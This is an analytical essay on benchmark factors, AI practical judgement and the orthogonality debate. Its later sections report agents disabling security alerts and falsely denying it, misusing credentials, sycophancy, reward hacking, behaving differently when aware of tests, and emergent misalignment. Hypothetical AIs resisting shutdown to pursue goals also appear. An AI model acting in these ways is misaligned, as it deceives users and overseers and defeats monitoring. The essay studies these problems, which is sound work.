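Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as a school might excel at physics, music and football either because its pupils are gifted at everything or because it is rich enough to hire a good teacher for each.

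The early history of language models supports the deep explanation. Models that had learned only to predict ordinary web text soon beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks. In the 2023 study by Burnell's group, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

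Kearns thinks the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the size of the AI systems. He built a statistical model in which size raises several distinct abilities, and those abilities produce the benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which fitted the data better for its complexity than an ordinary factor model did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that condenses a system's other benchmark scores into a few dimensions.

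Size isn't an ability, and it could improve a model's performance on many tasks without increasing any single general ability. But Kearns's result doesn't rule out that larger models do better because they have more of some single capacity. His data also come from a public leaderboard of downloadable models, while the leading companies usually keep the size of their best models secret.

The evidence for the contingent explanation comes from what companies do. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, but this did not also make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at advanced mathematics, according to Epoch AI. Companies also spend heavily on training material for one industry after another, which would be odd if every skill followed from one ability. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence than the Claude dimension, but grants that training for one industry might still help in others.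 Models from different companies could also share strengths because companies train them on much of the same internet text.

The benchmarks themselves may also be too similar. Kearns explains this problem in terms of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise nobody can show that the two benchmarks measure mathematics in particular rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

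AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but it is less clear that the benchmarks cover a wide enough range of abilities. Epoch AI analysed 15 to 17 benchmarks, grouped into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, though it warns that comparing models from many different years raises such figures. Most of these benchmarks consist of clearly worded problems with answers that a computer can check, which also lets developers use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of problem. Performance on vague problems with no agreed answer could follow a different pattern.

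The choice of tests would also help explain why the studies disagree about the number and size of the factors. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades making their test batteries cover most relevant human abilities, and AI researchers have not yet done the same for AI. They can't simply copy the list of human abilities, because models may not differ from one another in the same abilities as people do.

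All three explanations probably contain some truth. Correlations alone can't distinguish between them, just as they can't distinguish between Spearman's *g* and Thomson's overlapping samples. But AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can train one of two identical copies of a model on a single kind of task and see what else improves. Epoch AI suggests an easier test: find an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and see whether it correlates with the others. However, outsiders rarely know what a model has seen in training, and benchmarks that top models fail get more attention than those they do well on. The small model that solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 grids but hardly any of the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that skill may not spread far.

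A factor can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three dimensions, the first of which accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. Using only the weaker models, they forecast how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks. Kearns reports that these forecasts were more accurate than those based on model size or the amount of computing used.

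### Abilities that nobody has tested

The 90 percent in Krakauer's study is a share of the variation on five benchmarks. Adding a sixth that was unrelated to the others would have lowered the share to 75 percent, and adding five unrelated ones would have lowered it to 45 percent, with no change in any model. A high percentage is evidence that models have few separate abilities only if the tests cover the abilities models might have. METR (2026) came to a similar view of its own measure when it revised its tasks, and stressed that it needs to define which tasks it wants to measure.

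Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. If every model in a study scored zero on a memory test, the scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with other scores and the researcher would have to leave the test out. The general factor would then look just as strong as if every model had scored perfectly on it.

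Abilities can rise together perfectly and still be at very different levels. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 percent on mathematics, and 4, 6 and 8 percent on keeping a year-long project on track. The two sets of scores correlate at exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variation. But even the best model scores only 8 percent on the project task, so a person would still be a better choice to manage a building site.

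## Do high-scoring AI systems show practical and social judgement?

Many critics think AI is something like the mathematician with the furniture shop, who is brilliant at problems that someone else has written down but poor at most of what running a shop requires. Strong correlations between benchmarks can't refute this view, so researchers have to test practical and social competence directly, one kind at a time.

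### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of these projects for pay. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, then three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

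In October 2025 the best of six agents completed 2.5 percent of the projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Agents handed in eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and pictures of a house that looked different from each angle. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

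Part of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. It added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Even so, a model that would have satisfied two clients in five is not hopeless at practical work, which critics could fairly say of models a year earlier. Its failures with the other three may also make it look worse than it is, since Mazeika and colleagues give no score for a second human freelancer attempting the same projects.

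In one project the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to catch this. When the Center tried an AI system as the judge, the system accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. The AI judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order.

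On METR's software tasks, models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The Center found no such decline across freelance projects. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

The index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are also well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Before each task begins, somebody has already noticed the problem, agreed what the client wants and collected the files. The mathematician might also have done well on such projects.

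Other tests make the agent find the facts. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model can score this low while meeting most requirements. If it had a 70 percent chance of meeting each of ten unrelated requirements, it would meet all ten about 3 percent of the time. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that they could have found only by combining several sources. An employer would find these oversights harder to catch.

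Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent. The next month Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general index of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including these two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and other employers may have lower standards.

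### Diagnosis by asking questions

A doctor has to choose what to ask before knowing which facts will matter. Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO on this skill in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The system started with a simulated patient's complaint, then asked questions and ordered tests until it was ready to name a disease. Generalist physicians tried the same cases, working alone but able to consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports the results.

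| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system's tests would also have cost about a third to a half as much as the physicians'. A system could raise its accuracy by ordering more tests, so the lower cost is evidence that it chose its tests well.

In practice, a specialist or a team would handle the hardest cases, but UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that neither took part in the comparison. In the 2025 version of the study, the doctors had no reference materials and got 19.9 percent right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Reference materials would not have closed the gap with the AI system, since doctors who had them still got barely more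 than a third right.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that confer like a panel of doctors, but most of its skill evidently comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9 percent of the difficult cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. So a general model not built for diagnosis already asked good questions.

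The emergency cases all ended in admission to hospital, and medical journals publish difficult cases because somebody was seriously ill. Neither set therefore tests whether the system can recognise a patient who needs only rest and reassurance, which is much of a family doctor's work. Simulated patients also have no reason to hide facts such as how much they drink. Microsoft plans to compare the system's advice with doctors' decisions for consenting patients at a Boston hospital. Inc. Russia mentions a *Lancet* study in which Google has already tried its own system, AMIE, in real urgent-care visits with doctors watching. The results so far do show that AI can cope with some problems that don't come with all the facts, contrary to what critics have said.

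### Emotional intelligence tests and real conversations

In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. The test-taker reads about a situation and chooses what somebody in it feels, or how best to respond. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original studies. GPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests. When 467 people took the old and new versions, the versions were equally difficult, and scores on them correlated at 0.46.

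These scores help to predict exam results in people, but they may mean something else in a machine. Language models have an advantage on any test where the right answer is the one that most people or most experts would choose, because pretraining teaches them to predict what people write. A model that had learned the usual answer would say that the woman who smiles to hide her contempt is happy, as the nineteen viewers do. A written test also describes the situation, so the model doesn't have to notice, for example, that a colleague has gone quiet.

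The gap between choosing the best response and acting on it is smaller for a chatbot than for a person, because a chatbot acts by writing. Researchers can therefore study what it writes when someone asks for help.

Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with people in 2025. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who talked to a flattering model about a conflict became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

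A model can thus pick the best way to settle a quarrel on a test and then make a real quarrel worse. The cause may be its training rather than a lack of knowledge about people. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users who have just behaved badly tend to give high ratings to responses that say they did nothing wrong. This can discourage models from giving the criticism that a good friend would sometimes give.

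People may value even good advice less when a machine gives it. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues published nine studies with 6,282 participants. People found AI-written replies less empathetic and supportive when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them. Better wording wouldn't remove that difference, because it came from people's beliefs about who wrote the replies.

### Admitting ignorance

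Johnson and colleagues, who proposed building wise machines, thought AI systems were especially weak at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Artificial Analysis measures one part of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm calculates how often a model guessed rather than declined on the questions it didn't answer correctly. The last column below applies these rates to four models, assuming for comparison that each knew the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions.

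| Model, autumn 2026 | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 |

All four systems in this example know the same amount, but the first is wrong in 28 percent of the answers it gives, and the last in about 3 percent. A doctor looking up a dose would care far more about that difference than about a few extra points on a science benchmark.

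The Gemini figures show that inventing answers is no longer a weakness of all language models. The rates don't follow general ability either, since Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in the month when it measured the 59 percent. Guessing may be more of a habit than an incapacity. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a student who always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one who leaves blanks, and most benchmarks have no such penalty. (A model could also get a perfect rate by declining every question, so the figure is useful only beside its accuracy.)

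Knowing one's limits takes more than knowing which facts one lacks. The neighbour who recommended his cousin's restaurant might have admitted that he didn't know its turnover. He was wrong to trust his own judgement about whether the cousin could run it, and a quiz can't reveal that kind of mistake.

### Easy questions, asked twice

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, with text or pictures, of the everyday kind that models sometimes get wrong. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. In the accompanying paper, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues report that the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

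If a model has a 97 percent chance of success on each try, and its errors are unrelated, it will be right five times in a row 86 percent of the time. The 86 percent figure is therefore compatible with occasional slips spread over many questions, and doesn't have to mean that there are simple things models can't understand. Such slips hardly matter to someone who asks a single question, but an agent that took fifty such steps without checking any of them would finish without an error only about 22 percent of the time.

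Most of the remaining errors also have little to do with common sense. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Practical problems usually come with irrelevant facts, and judgement includes ignoring them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems and added an irrelevant detail to some of them. When models gave answers without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.2 to 43.6 percent. The mathematician in her shop would have had hundreds of irrelevant details and would have had to identify them herself.

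People also make mistakes when a problem changes slightly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed too. Both people and models could be accurate on one version and inaccurate on another that seemed to need the same understanding. People who got a question wrong once were also much more likely to get it wrong again, so inattention alone doesn't explain their errors. If this sort of failure proves that models only match patterns, as critics often claim, then people often only match patterns too.

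### What an instruction permits

Instructions never cover everything, so whoever follows them has to work out what the person giving them would want. Aristotle made a similar point about laws. When a general law fits a case badly, a fair judge asks what the lawmaker would have said about it.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on the company's chat service. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts. A new employee given the same instruction would be unlikely to interpret it that way. One of the two agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

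Two cases can't show how often this happens. Tests give a better idea, but an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI recently compared behaviour in tests and in real use, using models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. It was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. But OpenAI has also searched for rarer failures, and found models inventing replacement records without telling the user and using other people's credentials to finish a task.

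The critics' case is well supported here. These systems are among the most capable that exist, yet they misjudged what a reasonable person would have meant, which few office workers find difficult to work out. A misunderstanding could explain the disabled alerts, but it is a poor explanation for the false denial. The denial suggests that the problem is sometimes what an agent is trying to do.

### Moral advice

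Of the tests that researchers have given to many models, tests of moral reasoning come closest to measuring wisdom. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They may have been rewarding a considerate tone, though Appiah also writes for a general audience.

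Advice can be good each time it is given and still be inconsistent. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in the same year that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, while the people in their study did not. Such a model might say "no" both to someone who asks whether to report a friend and to someone who asks whether to keep quiet about the same friend. The models also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, but they were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

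In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published a benchmark that grades a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, such as naming a person whose interests are at stake. Scores on mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well models did on the benchmark, and larger models were not reliably better. If that finding holds for newer models, moral reasoning is one ability that does not improve along with the others.

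All three studies test sound judgement about other people's problems, which Aristotle called understanding. They don't show how a model would act itself. For example, a model that advises a stranger to be honest might still lie about having switched off an alarm.

### Problems that nobody has set

Models have proved the critics wrong on almost every sort of written problem, including those where the solver has to ask for the facts. They haven't yet done so on commissioned work, but they are improving quickly. The critics are still right that a high general score is a poor guide to whether a model will admit ignorance, tell a user something unwelcome or read an instruction sensibly. Leading models differ a good deal on these points, and an overall ranking doesn't show which ones do better.

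There is much less evidence on whether AI systems can notice problems that nobody has set them, over months of dealing with people who want things from them. In the closest experiment, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into giving discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claude announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

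Newer models mostly made a profit when Anthropic repeated the experiment later that year, though one was keen to fix a future price for onions until an employee mentioned that American law bans trading in onion futures. Current models would probably do better than those, which are now old. But a single shop is weak evidence, especially when its customers enjoy teasing the manager. A fairer test would have models and human managers run similar businesses for a year or more and diagnose problems without help, such as the loss of their longest-standing customers.

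## Does greater intelligence bring better aims?

The swindler who took the retired teacher's savings had what Aristotle called cleverness. If "intelligence" means cleverness, she could become far more intelligent and still be a swindler. If it also includes practical wisdom, a fully intelligent person couldn't want to rob a pensioner, because wanting to would show a lack of practical wisdom. Both statements are nearly true by definition, so we can't use them to predict how a powerful AI system will behave.

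Changing a definition can't make anyone safer. If we defined "driver" to exclude drunk people, there would be no drunk drivers, but the roads would be just as dangerous.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrower sense of skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, and here it means that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

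The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill to pursue any final goal.
3. Gaining more of the skill need not change an agent's final goal.
4. Therefore almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

The second premise is easy to accept. A navigation program finds the fastest route to a bank whether the driver wants to open an account or rob it. Bostrom says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

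The third premise is more controversial. A critic could say that an intelligent agent would discover that some goals are bad, and that this discovery would move it to give them up. Bostrom can draw on Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On Hume's view, someone who believes it would be good to help a stranger still needs a desire, such as the desire to do good, to act on that belief. An AI system without that desire could know its goal was bad and keep pursuing it.

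Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom suggests three ways to do without it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he planned well, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

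The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that giving a system a particular goal might be very hard in practice. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people confuse the thesis with two stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The other is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so that attempts to give AI good aims will very probably fail. Cooper is right that the thesis supports neither, because knowing that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible doesn't tell us how likely it is.

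### Müller and Cannon's objection

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that such a system could wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
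2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it, since a program that is superhuman only at Go can't escape anyone's control. The second is plausible only for what they call instrumental intelligence, the skill at reaching given goals that Legg and Hutter's formula measures. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

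Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence could be enough for both premises. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. According to those who warn of extinction, it might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would supposedly never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can reason beyond the game far enough to consider robbing a bank, they see no reason why it couldn't also question its goal.

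### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it could judge other goals only by its present one. A system with the goal of making paperclips, for example, would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep its goal.

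Bostrom had already listed keeping one's goals and staying in existence among the things that are useful for almost any final goal. Both have exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip system and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system makes protecting ecosystems its goal instead. The system changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

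On this account the line isn't arbitrary. The Go program considers robbing a bank because the money would help it win, just as the swindler considers befriending the teacher's daughter because that would help her steal. Neither idea brings them any closer to remorse. The program might also understand ethics very well. Häggström says it could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and reply that it cares about Go rather than the commandments.

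His reply is weaker where it assumes that the system has one fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent system couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a system that switched for that reason would never really have had the paperclip goal, though he admits this is somewhat circular. Few people have a single fixed goal, and he suggests that our flexibility may only show that we are confused about what we want. Language models may be more like us than like the paperclip system, since their behavior comes from a great deal of text and further training, and nobody writes a single goal into them.

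The two sides are closer than they seem. Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly. They deny that this would be superintelligence, and they think it would call for different methods of control. A system that can't consider anything beyond its task would be easier to stop, but one that was good enough at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could be hard to stop even if it didn't match people at everything. Häggström's reply therefore answers the charge that the argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence".

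### Would a system that understood ethics act on it?

Müller and Cannon could still argue that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it, as Kant believed. Häggström accepts that this would defeat most of his reasoning, but he points out that it requires three claims:

- objective moral truths exist;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them;
- any such agent that learns them will act on them.

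He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Suppose someone thinks the first is 70 percent likely, and that each of the others is 70 percent likely if the ones before it are true. That makes the chance of all three being true only 34 percent, so even this fairly optimistic person should want some other protection against a system with bad aims.

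Bostrom responds to the second claim. A system might be an excellent planner but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths, much as a brilliant engineer may be tone-deaf. Moral realism could then be true without making the system safer.

Objective morality might also not favour human beings. If pleasure is all that matters, a system that acted on this truth might turn us all into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has considered a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

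So the orthogonality thesis still stands as a claim about what is possible, because nobody has shown that skill at reaching goals has to bring good goals with it. It leaves open which goals AI systems will actually have. Häggström reports a middle position suggested by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which systems that revise their goals might end up at one of a limited number of goals, and developers would have to start each system close to a good one. Researchers can't observe a system's aims directly, but they can test whether more capable systems behave better.

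### Safety benchmarks and general ability

In 2024 many developers reported rising scores on benchmarks of ethics, honesty and other safety properties. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether these benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. They extracted a general factor from 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. This factor accounted for 71 percent of the variation in those scores. The researchers then compared each model's rank on the factor with its rank on safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means more capable models tended to get safer scores.

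| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating people alike regardless of age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
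| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Math scores on the SAT and the ACT, another admissions test, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, the ETHICS benchmark was almost another test of general ability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present gains in ability as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing."

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising what is right but also more inclined to flatter the user. They suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge may track ability while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, though they warn that every benchmark needs checking separately. Their results fit Häggström's picture of a system that understands ethics but doesn't act on it, and count against the simple hope that greater ability will automatically bring good conduct.

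These results don't show that ability makes conduct worse. With 26 models, the true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.75. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the differences, and MACHIAVELLI scores varied little from model to model. If flattery comes from training on users' ratings, a more capable model may flatter more because it has learned better what users reward. The models are old, and the most capable ones listed were far weaker than today's.

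### Anthropic's misalignment scores

More recent results look better. Anthropic runs automated tests that score how often and how badly a model misbehaves, where lower is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models did better. The comparison came up when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss.

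These scores could mean that understanding improves aims. They could also reflect training, because Anthropic trained all four models to behave in ways it approves of, and a more capable model may just learn that behavior more thoroughly. A larger model trained to be ruthless might likewise become more ruthless than a smaller one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need large and small models that had received no training in good conduct, or the same training in bad conduct.

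Anthropic has reported that three kinds of training each reduced misconduct in tests that tempt a model to misbehave: training on documents that fit the company's written principles for Claude, on good answers to difficult questions, and on a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. Most of these experiments used two existing models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement didn't depend on building a larger one.

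Kaplan has warned that the falling scores are harder to interpret because models are getting better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural tests. In 43 percent of the test records, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how those choices would have differed if the model had thought the situation was real.

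A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

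Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the OpenAI study that found models behaving better in real use than in tests, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) also varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose made them considerably worse. The line in peralice's experiment both mentioned a test and said what it measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded more to the stated purpose than to the fact of being tested.

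If a model behaves well only when it knows what the tester wants, its behavior is evidence that it understands the tester's values, but not that it shares them. So the falling misalignment scores show that larger Claude models behave better in Anthropic's tests, but are weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, and weaker still of what they would do with more power.

### Cheating at tasks

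During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to pass an automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan recently tested how often models do this. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 percent. But the rate was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

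OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. They also make some of the most capable models, so we can't tell from the ranking whether their models did well because of their ability or because of the companies' efforts to stop cheating. Such figures also depend heavily on the test: Fable 5.2's rate was 4.1 percent here and 34 percent in peralice's environment.

Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even a low rate of cheating matters if an agent often has the chance to cheat. If each chance carried an independent 0.8 percent risk, an agent with a hundred chances would be more likely than not to cheat at least once.

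An AI can reward hack without having a bad final goal. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but it had observed a willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Either problem can harm the people a system works for, but the distinction helps predict when the system will misbehave. One with a dangerous goal of its own might behave perfectly for months while waiting for an opportunity, whereas one that cuts corners will probably do so whenever a task is hard.

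### Emergent misalignment

The closest thing to a direct experiment on aims is to keep the same model and change a small part of its training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, and it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

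In one comparison, a model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the examples asked for it for a class on computer security. That model did not become malicious, so the code alone apparently did not cause the malice in the original experiment. The original model seems to have learned that it was the kind of assistant that secretly harms people, and then behaved like one in other conversations.

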